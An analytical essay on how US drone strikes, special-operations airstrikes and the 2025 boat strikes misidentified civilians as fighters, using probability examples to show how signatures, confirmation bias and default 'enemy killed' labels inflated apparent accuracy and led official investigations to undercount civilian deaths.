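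These errors compound. Suppose analysts link a phone number to the right person 90% of the time, and that person is carrying the phone 90% of the time. The phone then leads to the right person only 81% of the time, however precisely the drone locates it.

According to the former operator, the two forms of intelligence required for a strike in Yemen, where JSOC had almost no informants, were usually the phone signal and the drone's video. The video can confirm that someone is where the phone is, but it may not show whether he is the right man. The operator also credited phone tracking with killing terrorists and people who supported bomb attacks on American forces. A White House spokeswoman replied that assessments were never based on a single piece of information, but would not say whether strikes ever went ahead without human sources.

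The Pentagon study behind *The Drone Papers* supports part of the operator's account. It rated signals intelligence in Yemen and Somalia as "poor" and "limited", although such intelligence made up more than half of what was used to track targets there. Scahill believed that assessment but told Democracy Now! that it should be treated with caution. The task force that wrote the study was lobbying for more drones and surveillance aircraft, and the Pentagon was competing with the CIA for control of the campaign.

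### Uruzgan, February 21, 2010

American special forces and Afghan troops were operating in the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, when a Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada began watching three vehicles some distance away. The crew followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours.

A hostile explanation was available from the beginning, because intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack the force in the village, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). According to *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022), to justify a strike the attackers then had to find weapons, establish that the passengers were military-age males rather than women and children, and interpret the route as "tactical maneuvering" or "flanking".

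In a recorded conversation during the crew's search for weapons, the sensor operator, looking through an infrared camera, thought it odd that the passengers "all have a cold spot on their chest". The pilot said Afghans had been wrapping things in their clothes so that crews couldn't identify what they were carrying. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* observes that the crew treated its failure to see weapons as a sign of concealment. The crew also began calling the people "MAMs", for military-age males, after earlier calling them "individuals", "passengers" and "guys".

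This reasoning breaks a rule of probability. If seeing a weapon makes it more likely that a truck carries fighters, then looking for one and seeing none must make it less likely. Suppose the chance is 50% before anyone looks, and the camera would show a weapon in 60% of trucks carrying fighters and 30% of trucks carrying civilians. Seeing a weapon raises the chance to 67%, and seeing none lowers it to 36%. If fighters usually hide their weapons, seeing none lowers the chance by less, but it can't raise the chance unless civilians are more likely than fighters to display weapons.

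The crew also spotted two children near the vehicles but led the ground commander to believe that the convoy held only armed insurgents. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the passengers were civilians.

The passengers, all civilians, came from poor villages in the neighboring province of Daikundi, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. Some men hoped to find work in Iran. Others were students returning to university, or shopkeepers and mechanics going to buy stock and spare parts. Some of the men and women had medical appointments or were taking children to see relatives. More than 30 people shared three vehicles, which looked from the air like a convoy full of adult men.

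The military's inquiry found that 23 people died, according to Military Periscope (2010), while Davis and colleagues give at least 15. Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale of the Army concluded that the ground commander "lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles" and blamed the Predator crew's reports. In a separate investigation, Gen. Robert Otto of the Air Force wrote that the crew's poor communication allowed adolescents to be "transformed into military aged males". Type Investigations (2013) quotes both findings. The military's summary, which DVIDS published, also cited shortcomings in training and decision-making.

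### Datta Khel, March 17, 2011

At about 10:45 a.m., an American drone fired several missiles at a gathering of men near the bazaar in Datta Khel, in Pakistan's North Waziristan region. Airwars cites researchers from Stanford and New York University, who heard from witnesses that the men were sitting in two large circles about 12 feet apart. Vice's *The Forensics of a Lethal Drone Attack* reports that the CIA believed Taliban militants were staying in a nearby compound. A drone had killed four or five people in the area the day before.

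The United States has not published an inquiry, so some of the features that led to the strike have to be inferred. A large group of adult men had gathered near a suspected militant site, in a district that the Long War Journal called an al-Qaeda stronghold (*US Predators strike again in al Qaeda stronghold of Datta Khel*, 2011). This could fit several of the reported signatures.

The gathering was a jirga, a council held to settle a dispute, in this case over payment for mining rights. Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* reports that the Pakistani military had authorized it ten days earlier, that tribal police were present, and that at least 43 civilians died. The dead included a tribal policeman and an elder whose son described him as an admired mediator. Pakistan's army chief condemned an attack on "peaceful citizens".

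Some of the men were probably fighters. The journalist Pir Zubair Shah, who grew up in Waziristan, reported that a Pakistani intelligence official counted four among the dead, including a local commander linked to the Haqqani network, an armed group allied with the Taliban. Shah reported that 29 elders and tribesmen also died. On those figures, an analyst who classed everyone at the meeting as a fighter would have been correct for 4 of the 33 dead, or 12%. Even if the analyst had recognized the commander, his presence was poor evidence about the others, because a mining dispute could easily involve whichever armed group was powerful in the area.

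### Kabul, August 29, 2021

Three days before this strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans at a gate of Kabul's airport. The American military had intelligence that a second attack was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that analysts then saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound.

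Corollas are common in Afghanistan. If Kabul had 5,000 white ones and a single bomber was driving one of them, the description would match the bomber's car, but the odds against any particular white Corolla being that car would still be 4,999 to 1. Nearly all the suspicion of this car therefore depended on where it had stopped and whether the analysts were right about the compound.

US forces watched Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, drive around Kabul for eight hours before a Reaper drone fired a missile at his car. His ordinary actions, such as picking up a laptop bag, counted as evidence against him, The Intercept (2021) reported. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine other people, seven of them children, the youngest aged two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*.

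Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. His team interviewed 29 people and attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that he found no violation of the law of war and called the strike "an honest mistake". An initial military investigation had already reached much the same conclusions.

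The video showed evidence of a child two minutes before the strike. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study the footage, while the people responsible for the strike had hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. His full report remains classified. In 2023 a New York Times lawsuit forced the release of 66 redacted pages of the earlier investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

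### How an early label changes later evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Letting a belief guide an interpretation is sometimes reasonable. If a reliable informant reports that a truck is carrying rockets, a long blurred shape in the back is more likely to be a rocket than it would be in another truck. The analyst makes an error by counting the shape as independent confirmation of the report, because the report was the reason the analyst saw a rocket.

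Suppose the tip and the stop at the compound justified a 50% chance that the Corolla's driver was a bomber. He then does four things, such as collecting a bag or giving someone a lift, that a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to do. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance should still be 50%. But if the analysts expect a bomber and treat each action as twice as likely to come from one, the odds double four times, from even to 16 to 1, and they now believe there is a 94% chance that he is a bomber.

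Longer surveillance can make misidentification more likely because it gives analysts more ordinary actions to misinterpret. It helps if they look for evidence that would distinguish civilians from fighters, such as a child getting into the car, and are willing to lower their estimate that the target is a fighter when they see it. In Uruzgan, the crew saw children but did not change its classification of the group.

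### The defense of signature strikes

The CIA reportedly combined drone surveillance with other intelligence to check that the people it targeted were militants. Zenko quotes a New York Times report in which counterterrorism officials called their approach "simple logic". They reasoned that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a top al-Qaeda operative, are "probably up to no good".

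This argument has some force. If fighters make up a large share of the people under observation, most flags can be correct even when the signature is weak. *Drone Strikes*, a Heritage Foundation paper, concluded from public information that the United States took great care to attack only combatants, and it considered armed drones particularly well suited to doing so.

Heller accepts part of the defense in his legal analysis. In Lawfare's *Kevin Jon Heller's Interesting and Thoughtful Response*, he describes himself as more legally sympathetic to the drone program than most people on the left. Under his test, a strike is lawful only if the suspected behavior would make the person a lawful target and the attackers had enough evidence that it occurred.

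In his 2013 lecture, Heller accepted attacks on unknown people who were transporting weapons, not merely armed, and on known al-Qaeda compounds. He would allow an attack on a compound with mainly civilian uses only while it was in military use. He rejected three signatures outright: being a military-aged male in an area of known terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and traveling by truck in a group of armed men through al-Qaeda-controlled territory.

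In Heller's view, whether "facilitating" terrorism made someone a lawful target depended on what the word covered. Guiding an armed group or delivering ammunition during fighting could make someone a lawful target, but recruiting for the group, financing it or giving its fighters food and lodging could not. A villager who feeds armed men who come to his door is therefore not a lawful target. Many civilians near a conflict would match the signatures that Heller rejected. But his distinctions are legal, and he did not measure how often each signature was wrong.

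Defenders can also cite an American official's 2011 statement that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes, reported in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012). But Heller describes signature strikes as the "vast majority", which suggests there were more than twice as many of them. If so, they killed fewer wanted terrorists per strike than personality strikes did.

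Long observation is not sufficient to protect civilians. The Uruzgan crew watched for three and a half hours and the Kabul analysts for eight, and both mistook civilians for fighters. Before the January 2015 strike on a compound in Pakistan, nearly continuous surveillance failed to detect two hostages. These cases became known because they were failures, so they can't show how often long observation fails. There may have been many other occasions when observers recognized civilians and called off an attack.

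According to Type Investigations, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan said that it had never targeted and killed a military-age male who later proved not to be an insurgent. The force's own inquiry into the Uruzgan strike makes that claim very hard to accept.

Heller also doubted that the other intelligence was usually available. Confirming that an unknown man belongs to an armed group can require tracking him for a long time and combining intercepted calls with human sources. Signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-ranking militants, who were unlikely to receive that much attention. Many of the strikes also took place in Pakistan's tribal areas and parts of Yemen where such sources were scarce.

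The claim that fighters were concentrated among the people under observation is much harder to test. Datta Khel shows that a meeting in a militant stronghold can consist mostly of civilians, but that is only one case. Testing the claim across the campaign would require the signatures, the evidence behind each strike and some account of the people analysts watched but did not target. The government has kept the signatures and the evidence classified, and it has not published figures on the people it did not target.

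## How were unidentified dead people counted as enemies?

Finding out who was killed in a strike is one way to learn how often a signature was wrong. When American officials couldn't identify the dead, they often recorded them as enemies and changed the record only if contrary evidence turned up. A strike on the wrong people therefore counted as a success until such evidence appeared.

Suppose strikes kill 100 people, 40 of them civilians, and analysts receive enough evidence to clear two of the 40. They record two civilians and 98 enemies, so the error rate is 2% on paper and 40% in fact. Provided nobody clears a fighter by mistake:

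recorded civilian share = true civilian share × share of dead civilians whom someone clears

If nobody clears any of the dead, the recorded civilian share is zero, whatever the true share is. A recorded share of 2% could mean that 2% of the dead were civilians and investigators identified them all, or that more were civilians and investigators missed some. An agency can therefore lower its recorded share by investigating fewer deaths.

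Treating everyone as a civilian until proved a fighter distorts the count in the other direction. If the analysts could identify only 30 of the 60 fighters, they would record 70 civilians instead of 40. The legal presumption of civilian status works this way, but it is meant to restrain attackers, not to produce accurate statistics. For accurate statistics, analysts should count people whose status is unknown in a separate column.

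Counting the unidentified dead as enemies also makes an unreliable signature look accurate. An analyst who checks old strikes to see whether convoys of armed men were fighters will find almost no exceptions, because unidentified men killed in those convoys were recorded as enemies by default. The record is then a proxy label that largely repeats the original guess.

### The rule for military-age males

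In 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times reported that the Obama administration's method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proves them innocent after their deaths. The Intercept quotes a passage in which one official called this "guilt by association" and complained that colleagues would count seven dead men and conclude that all seven were militants.

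Current and former officials told NBC News that the CIA followed a similar rule, taking a dead person out of the combatant category only if a "preponderance of evidence" showed that the person was a civilian (Engel and Windrem, 2013, *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes*). A preponderance usually means "more likely than not", which is easier to meet than proof of innocence. But if no evidence reaches the agency, it still counts the person as a combatant.

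Even people outside the government collected less evidence about men. Noor Behram, a photojournalist who documented about a hundred strike sites in North Waziristan, told the New Yorker's Steve Coll that if a missile killed a fruit seller, the man's beard and long hair would be enough for others to take him for a militant. Behram therefore mainly photographed dead children, which made his pictures more persuasive but of little use in clearing the men whom the counting rule affected.

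The U.S. government denied that it counted all military-aged males as combatants, first in 2013 and again on July 1, 2016, when it published casualty totals. The totals appeared in the *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The denial was in a footnote, according to the American Society of International Law. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) repeated that military-aged males "may be non-combatants" and that officials did not deem everyone near a target to be a combatant.

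Read strictly, the denial is compatible with what the Times reported. Becker and Shane described a default with an exception, under which not all men are counted as combatants. The denial does not cover the most important case, a dead man about whom the government knows nothing. Officials may also have changed the practice between 2012 and 2016. A count of the adult men whom agencies had recorded as non-combatants would help settle the matter, but the 2016 summary gave only overall totals.

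ODNI's definition of "non-combatant" excludes anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense", so, like the definition in the 2013 rules, it depends on the targeting judgment that the count should be used to check.

### "Other militants"

In 2013 two news organizations obtained classified records of the strikes in Pakistan. Landay (2013), in *Obama’s drone war kills ‘others,’ not just al Qaida leaders*, reviewed intelligence reports for the McClatchy newspapers. The reports estimated up to 482 deaths in the year ending in September 2011. Analysts had "assessed" at least 265 of the dead (55%) as Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists rather than senior al-Qaeda leaders. The reports listed one civilian death. News accounts from the same months named six top al-Qaeda leaders among the dead.

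The 265 were not necessarily civilians. Of the 95 strikes Landay reviewed for that year, 43 hit groups other than al-Qaeda, including the Haqqani network and factions of the Pakistani Taliban. His finding mainly contradicts the administration's public claim that it targeted only senior leaders of al-Qaeda and allied groups who were plotting attacks on Americans.

The word "assessed" matters for the error rate because an assessment is an estimate. Suppose the analysts were 80% sure about each of the 265 people and were right 80% of the time. About 53 of the dead would then not have been extremists. The reports would still list all 265 as extremists, because the total counts each person under the most likely label and leaves out the uncertainty.

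NBC's documents described 114 strikes between September 2010 and October 2011 and listed about 600 dead. For 26 of the strikes, which accounted for about a quarter of the deaths, the documents described the dead only as "other militants". The CIA used this label when it could not determine which group people belonged to. For four more strikes, the dead were described only as "foreign fighters".

The same label covered men who were known to be fighters but whose group was unknown, for instance because they were firing rockets at a base, and men who had merely been near suspicious people. For some attacks, the documents gave a range for the number killed, such as "seven to 10", but included no similar doubt about whether the dead were combatants.

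The one civilian in NBC's documents was a woman, the wife or girlfriend of an al-Qaeda leader, so the CIA had recorded no civilian men in 14 months of strikes. Zenko, who had skimmed the documents before NBC interviewed him, wrote in *Refining the Obama Administration’s Drone Strike Narrative* that the total was plausible only if the administration was counting military-age males as combatants. He also thought that NBC and McClatchy had apparently used some of the same records, so their figures should not count as two independent findings.

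Three former senior officials told NBC that some people in the White House worried that the CIA had ignored or missed mistakes. But about half a dozen current and former counterterrorism officials said that signature strikes generally killed combatants, even when nobody knew who they were. Both statements can be true, since strikes that generally killed combatants could still have killed many civilians.

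The documents include the March 2011 strike on the jirga at Datta Khel. The CIA listed 20 to 22 dead, all as "other militants", but by the Pakistani count that Shah reported, only four of the 33 dead were fighters. American officials defended the label by telling the Associated Press that the men had been heavily armed and had behaved like militants linked to al-Qaeda. The officials were using the signature itself as evidence that the signature had been correct.

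The Associated Press also asked villagers about ten strikes over 18 months. They said about 70% of the dead were militants and the rest were civilians or tribal police. Villagers can be mistaken or afraid to speak freely, and the jirga strike may account for much of the other 30%. Still, they were not simply denying that the strikes killed militants, and their estimate is far from the CIA's one civilian in about 600.

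### The best and worst cases

According to NBC's figures, the CIA recorded one civilian among about 600 dead, and about 150 people whose affiliation it did not know. These figures can set limits on the number of civilians killed but can't establish it, because it depends on who those 150 people were.

| Civilians among the "other militants" | Total civilians | Share of all the dead |
|---|---|---|
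| None | 1 | 0.2% |
| One-third | 51 | 8.5% |
| Two-thirds | 101 | 17% |
| All | 151 | 25% |

If the CIA's other labels were correct, the civilian share was between 0.2% and 25%, and the positive predictive value was between 75% and 99.8%. The CIA's total matches the best case, in which every unknown person was a fighter.

Evidence about individual strikes can narrow the range. If Shah's count for Datta Khel is right, 29 civilians died there, which raises the minimum number of civilian deaths to 30. The total death toll also rises by about 12, because the CIA counted fewer deaths there than Shah did. Correcting this one entry raises the civilian share to at least 5%, about 30 times the recorded figure.

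The 25% upper limit may be too low. If 10% of the roughly 450 people whom the CIA did assign to a category were also civilians, it would rise to about 33%, and it would rise further if officials had missed bodies at other sites. The limit also leaves out uncertainty about the "foreign fighters", for whom NBC gave no separate death toll.

### Operation Haymaker

Similar counting problems affected strikes on named people. Operation Haymaker was an American special operations campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in northeastern Afghanistan. According to an intelligence source who leaked slides about it, every mission began with one person to find. The military recorded a "jackpot" if it killed or captured that person. It labeled the unidentified dead "enemy killed in action" (EKIA).

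One slide covers five months in 2012. The first five rows below come from The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, and the last is calculated from them by division.

| | Airstrikes | Ground raids |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People killed | 155 | 2 |
| People captured | none reported | 61 |
| Jackpots | 19 | 13 |
| Success rate on the slide | 70% | 48% |
| Jackpots as a share of those killed or captured | 12% | 21% |

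The 70% is 19 jackpots divided by 27 airstrikes. It measures how often a strike killed its intended target, which a commander could reasonably want to know, but it would be the same whether each strike killed one person or fifty. Dividing the jackpots by the number of people killed gives 12%. According to The Intercept, the military classified all 136 other people killed as enemies.

It is unclear from the slide whether the 155 dead include the 19 jackpots. If they don't, 155 other people were killed and the jackpot share falls to 11%. The share was also unusually low in those five months. Over the campaign's 14 months, airstrikes killed 219 people, with 35 jackpots, or 16%. Outside the five months, the share was 25%, or 16 of 64.

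The source said the military used the EKIA label unless evidence proved that a dead person was either not a military-age male or not a combatant. This closely resembles the rule the Times reported for the administration's count of drone casualties, although the source was describing a military campaign in Afghanistan. One source's account would be weak evidence alone, but one of the slides shows the label in use.

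That slide records a drone strike on Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander. The military had picked up signals from a compound where he was known to sleep, and five military-age males were in the area. Analysts matched one man on the video to the signals, and the drone killed him. The results line listed one EKIA and a jackpot still "pending", so the military had recorded the man as an enemy before confirming who he was.

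Five days after that strike, NATO announced that an Afghan and coalition force had killed Munib the day before. The announcement may have been a misleading description of the drone strike. If Munib died in a later operation, the drone had killed someone else, and nothing on the slide would have required the military to remove that man from the enemy total. The slide lists the dead man as EKIA while the jackpot is pending, which also suggests that EKIA totals include jackpots and so supports the figure of 136 others.

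Civilian casualties appear explicitly in only one place in the leaked material, a summary of more than 2,000 missions by a special operations task force across Afghanistan between September 2011 and September 2012. It lists 14 civilian casualty "events". The source called this number "highly suspect" and said the true number was much higher, but gave no estimate.

### The people beside the target

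The Intercept concluded that nearly nine out of ten people killed in the five months were not the intended targets. Jurecic (2015), in *What The Intercept Found in "The Drone Papers"*, objected that this makes the strikes sound as if they hit random strangers. When a missile destroys a commander's convoy, the other men in it are probably fighters too, even if nobody knows their names, and the laws of war may permit killing them. Jurecic accepted that the EKIA ("enemy killed in action") label confirmed the Times report and could conceal civilians. But The Intercept's figure combines unidentified fighters with civilians.

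Jurecic is right about the 12% figure. It is the share of the dead who were the intended target, and the share who were fighters was almost certainly higher. The slide doesn't show how many of the 136 others were fighters. If nine in ten were, about 14 civilians died, or 9% of all the dead. If only half were, the number is 68, or 44%.

Being near a target is stronger evidence that a man is an enemy in some settings than in others. Men traveling with a commander in an armed convoy have chosen to be with him, but men in a house where he sleeps may be relatives or hosts, and men at a meeting may be there to discuss a timber contract. The source said that when intelligence suggested a target might be in a group of men, the military would go ahead with the strike. He thought the military was often treating physical proximity as evidence that the men were enemies.

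Jurecic's argument also depends on the target being present. With one target per mission, 19 jackpots in 27 airstrikes leave eight strikes without a confirmed jackpot. If those eight killed as many people on average as the others, about 46 of the 155 dead were killed in strikes that may have missed their target. In some of these strikes, the target may have been there and escaped, or died without anyone confirming it. Where he was absent, the people killed were not with him, so the argument gives no reason to think they were fighters.

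Most of the people soldiers captured in the raids were not the intended targets either, so finding the wanted man among other people was difficult on the ground too. But soldiers could question the 48 other prisoners and release any they had captured by mistake, whereas a person killed by mistake in an airstrike could be recorded as an enemy.

### The boat strikes

The American attacks on alleged drug boats, which began in September 2025, raise the same problem. CNN's *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports at least 81 vessels destroyed by December 1. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reports at least 248 dead, including two killed on December 5. Who the dead were matters more than the small difference between the death counts.

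In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, announced that 21 strikes had killed 82 "narco-terrorists", according to U.S. Southern Command. Around the same time, The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025) reported that the same strikes had killed at least 83 civilians. All of these deaths were errors by The Intercept's count, and none were by the Pentagon's. Learning the name of everyone killed would not reconcile the totals, because the Pentagon and The Intercept disagree about whether smuggling drugs makes someone a lawful target.

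Names would still help answer the narrower question of whether everyone aboard was a smuggler. Wilson said that American intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are". But seven government officials told The Intercept that the military had admitted in classified briefings to not knowing exactly whom it was killing. Pentagon briefers had also told Representative Sara Jacobs that they did not need to identify the people aboard.

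The order behind the strikes seems to support Jacobs's account. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued it on August 5, 2025, and it reportedly did not require the military to positively identify anyone before an attack. The federal judge Engelmayer (2026) noted this in *Opinion & Order*, in a case about the strikes' secret legal basis. The military may have identified some people anyway.

Officials have given Congress conflicting accounts of the first boat, on which 11 people died. Adm. Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told lawmakers that intelligence officials had confirmed the identities of all 11 and that everyone was on an approved target list, according to NBC reporting in The Independent's *Admiral tells lawmakers that all 11 people on alleged drug boat*. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) reports that a senior officer on the Pentagon's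 Joint Staff later said at a briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking.

It is hard to see how both could be right, since a trafficking victim would have no obvious reason to be on a list of narco-terrorists. The number of people aboard makes the officer's suggestion plausible. Almost all the other strikes killed between one and four people, and a government source told Turse that putting 11 on a drug boat would be very risky for a cartel. This evidence is only circumstantial, but the military's case against people on the boats also relies on inference from what a boat is doing.

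The dead can't be tried, but trials of survivors could have provided a check on the military's claims. By the end of October 2025, three people were known to have survived the attacks. The United States had prosecuted none of them, so no court had tested the military's claim about them. Pentagon officials told Jacobs that they could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because they could not meet the evidentiary burden, according to The Intercept. This doesn't show that the survivors were innocent, since a criminal conviction requires far stronger proof than a strike, and some officials thought the government might be protecting secret sources.

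### The legal argument for the boat strikes

The government argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would allow it to use lethal force against lawful targets without first trying to arrest them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the argument in a memo dated September 5, 2025, three days after the first strike. The memo is still secret. Judge Engelmayer ruled in September 2026 that the government had adopted it as "working law". In October he refused to withdraw an order for information on who had seen the memo. That information could determine whether it stays secret.

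Officials told The Intercept (2025) that the memo approving the boat strikes treats the drugs as the military target because selling them raises money for the cartels. *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump’s Claims* (Goddard, 2025) quotes New York Times reporting that the premise of an armed conflict relies heavily on the White House's own assertions.

Targeting the cargo does not by itself make the people aboard enemies. An attacker may be allowed to destroy a truck full of ammunition, but a civilian driving it remains a civilian unless something else changes his status. Calling all the dead "narco-terrorists" therefore requires a separate argument about the people.

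Another Justice Department memo, on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, makes such an argument. In discussing the boats, it asserts that civilians take a direct part in hostilities by "assisting in war-sustaining activities". Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* responds that such assistance is not direct participation. In a separate analysis, Just Security found no legal basis for attacking the drugs, the boats or the people under either human rights law, which it considers the law that applies, or the law of armed conflict.

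The Maduro memo's argument greatly expands who counts as a lawful target. If helping to move drugs is enough, almost any crew member of a drug boat qualifies, and his identity matters little. Even then, the argument wouldn't cover a passenger who was not helping, such as a trafficking victim, or the crew of a boat that carried no drugs. Finding such errors would require evidence about the people and the cargo, much of which is lost when a strike destroys the boat. In December 2025 lawmakers were still asking for the criteria that the military used to distinguish combatants from civilians, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Admiral tells lawmakers there was no ‘kill them all’ order*.

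## How many wrongful deaths did official investigations miss?

Nobody can give a total, because civilian deaths that officials never recorded are missing from the files an auditor would search. The best evidence comes from reporters who visited bombed sites and compared what they learned with the official figures. In three areas of northern Iraq, they documented 75 civilian deaths, none of which the American-led coalition had acknowledged. At other sites in Iraq and Syria, where the military had admitted killing civilians, the true death toll was often nearly double the official one.

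Some of these errors involve labels such as EKIA (enemy killed in action), since a villager whom nobody cleared may remain in the records as a dead fighter. Other deaths are missing from the records because the camera didn't capture a body or an official rejected the report.

### From an allegation to an official death

The armed force that caused the harm normally carries out the first inquiry, according to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Series*. Someone has to report the harm first, and survivors often can't. Rahat Gul, an Afghan whose son died in an American strike on pine nut farmers, said, "We wouldn't even know where and how to file an official complaint." Outside groups report some of the harm instead. All 11 new allegations from Yemen noted in a Pentagon report came from the Yemeni group Mwatana and a Columbia Law School clinic, the two organizations wrote in Responsible Statecraft.

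The fullest record of official investigations into civilian casualties comes from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) analyzed 1,311 confidential assessments that the New York Times had obtained, out of at least 2,866. Military staff ran each allegation through a checklist, looked for a matching strike in their logs and, in the minority of cases that got that far, reviewed the video. They judged 216 cases (16%) "credible", meaning it was "more likely than not" that the strike had caused civilian casualties.

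A death therefore has to pass several steps before it enters the official count. Leaving aside false allegations that staff accept:

recorded deaths = actual deaths × share reported × share matched to a strike × share judged credible × share of victims found

If each of the four shares is 70%, the official count includes only 24% of the deaths.

Under the "more likely than not" standard, the official count depends on how much evidence investigators collect. Suppose ten allegations each describe one death and each has a 40% chance of being true. We would expect about four deaths, but the official count is zero. If each has a 60% chance, we would expect about six deaths, and the official count is ten. When investigators collect little evidence, many true allegations never rise above 50%, so the deaths they describe are not counted.

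More than half of the rejected cases in Khan's files were rejected because staff found no matching strike in the area, or too many possible matches. In January 2017 an officer looked into reports of a strike on a funeral in west Mosul by checking the logs for the nearest cemetery. Mourners there gather at home, and the video that came with the reports showed the entrance to a house. The officer closed the case, but Khan found that 11 people had died.

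The coalition's strike logs had gaps, although an Air Force captain who assessed allegations told Khan and Gopal (2017) that it had "100 percent accountability" of where it used its weapons. *The Uncounted* reports that the coalition had published a video of its direct hit on a water plant in the Iraqi town of Qaiyara. Coalition analysts still told the reporters that it had probably not bombed the plant, because the nearest logged strike was 600 meters away.

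When a case reached video review, the evidence was often footage from the aircraft that had filmed the target. On January 6, 2017, a strike in Mosul's Zerai neighborhood killed 16 people in three family homes. The military had 82 seconds of footage from after the strike, saw no civilians in it and rejected the allegation. It accepted the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the Times. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed building for fear of a second strike, so a short clip could end before anyone brought out a body.

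Checking the video after a strike is also a poor safeguard because it tends to repeat the errors made before the strike. A man hidden from the camera by a shop awning before the strike may still be hidden afterwards. In June 2016, a strike on one motorcyclist near Mosul University killed five civilians and wounded four. The military recorded two injuries, both to people visible in the footage before the strike.

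An analyst who captured such footage told Khan that superiors often had the cameras "look somewhere else" when they knew they had hit a bad target. If this single anonymous account is true, footage was most likely to be missing when investigators needed it most.

### Site visits and interviews

Researchers from Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict studied 228 official investigations into incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. The Center's *In Search of Answers* describes the study's scope, and Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* reports the main results. Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5% of the cases and visited the site in 16%. They sometimes made up for this by asking witnesses to travel to them or local partners to collect photographs, but rarely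 explained why they had done neither.

In the 1,311 files that Khan analyzed, investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Most of these files were first assessments, so they aren't equivalent to the 228 investigations, which someone had thought worth opening and many of which were in places where American troops were on the ground. But a first assessment decides whether a fuller investigation happens, and officials recommended one in fewer than 12% of the credible cases.

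In March 2017, an airstrike aimed at two snipers brought down a building in Mosul's al-Jadida neighborhood and killed more than 100 civilians. The military sent a team of 12 to the site, which learned over several weeks that dozens of people had been sheltering in the basement. Neither the American nor the Iraqi forces had known they were there, so a search of internal records could not have revealed it. Priyanka Motaparthy, who co-wrote the study, told The Intercept (2020) that investigators who skip such evidence may fail to understand "what exactly was hit".

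That matters for measuring a classifier, because its false alarms are the strikes on misidentified people or buildings. According to the Pentagon's files, misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Some of the difference arises because Khan's sites included cases the military had rejected. Two researchers on an official 2018 study had predicted the rest in a dissenting footnote, which said that with few troops on the ground, the military would systematically undercount its misidentifications.

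### Visiting every strike in three places

A count based on allegations misses any strike that nobody complained about. Khan and Gopal avoided this problem by choosing three areas of Iraq's Nineveh province and visiting every site there that an airstrike had hit while Islamic State was in control. They visited 103 sites in the town centers of Shura and Qaiyara and the Aden neighborhood of Mosul.

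The reporters used satellite images to find the damage and left out buildings destroyed by ground fighting or demolition. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and mapped the houses where Islamic State members had lived. They checked each death with local officials, security forces or health workers. The Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, so coalition analysts in Qatar then compared the coordinates with their own logs.

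| Strikes included | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 meters of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 |
| Within 600 meters | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 |
| All sites, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | about 20% | 75 |

The coalition reported that 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157. The rate found on the ground was 31 times as high, or about one in five.

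The 31-fold figure comes from comparing three built-up areas with the whole of Iraq, where many strikes may have hit open country with few civilians, so it can't be used to scale up the national death toll. The strictest version is also based on only 30 strikes. Treating them as a random sample, which they were not, gives a plausible range of 8% to 39% for the true rate, and even the low end is 12 times the official rate.

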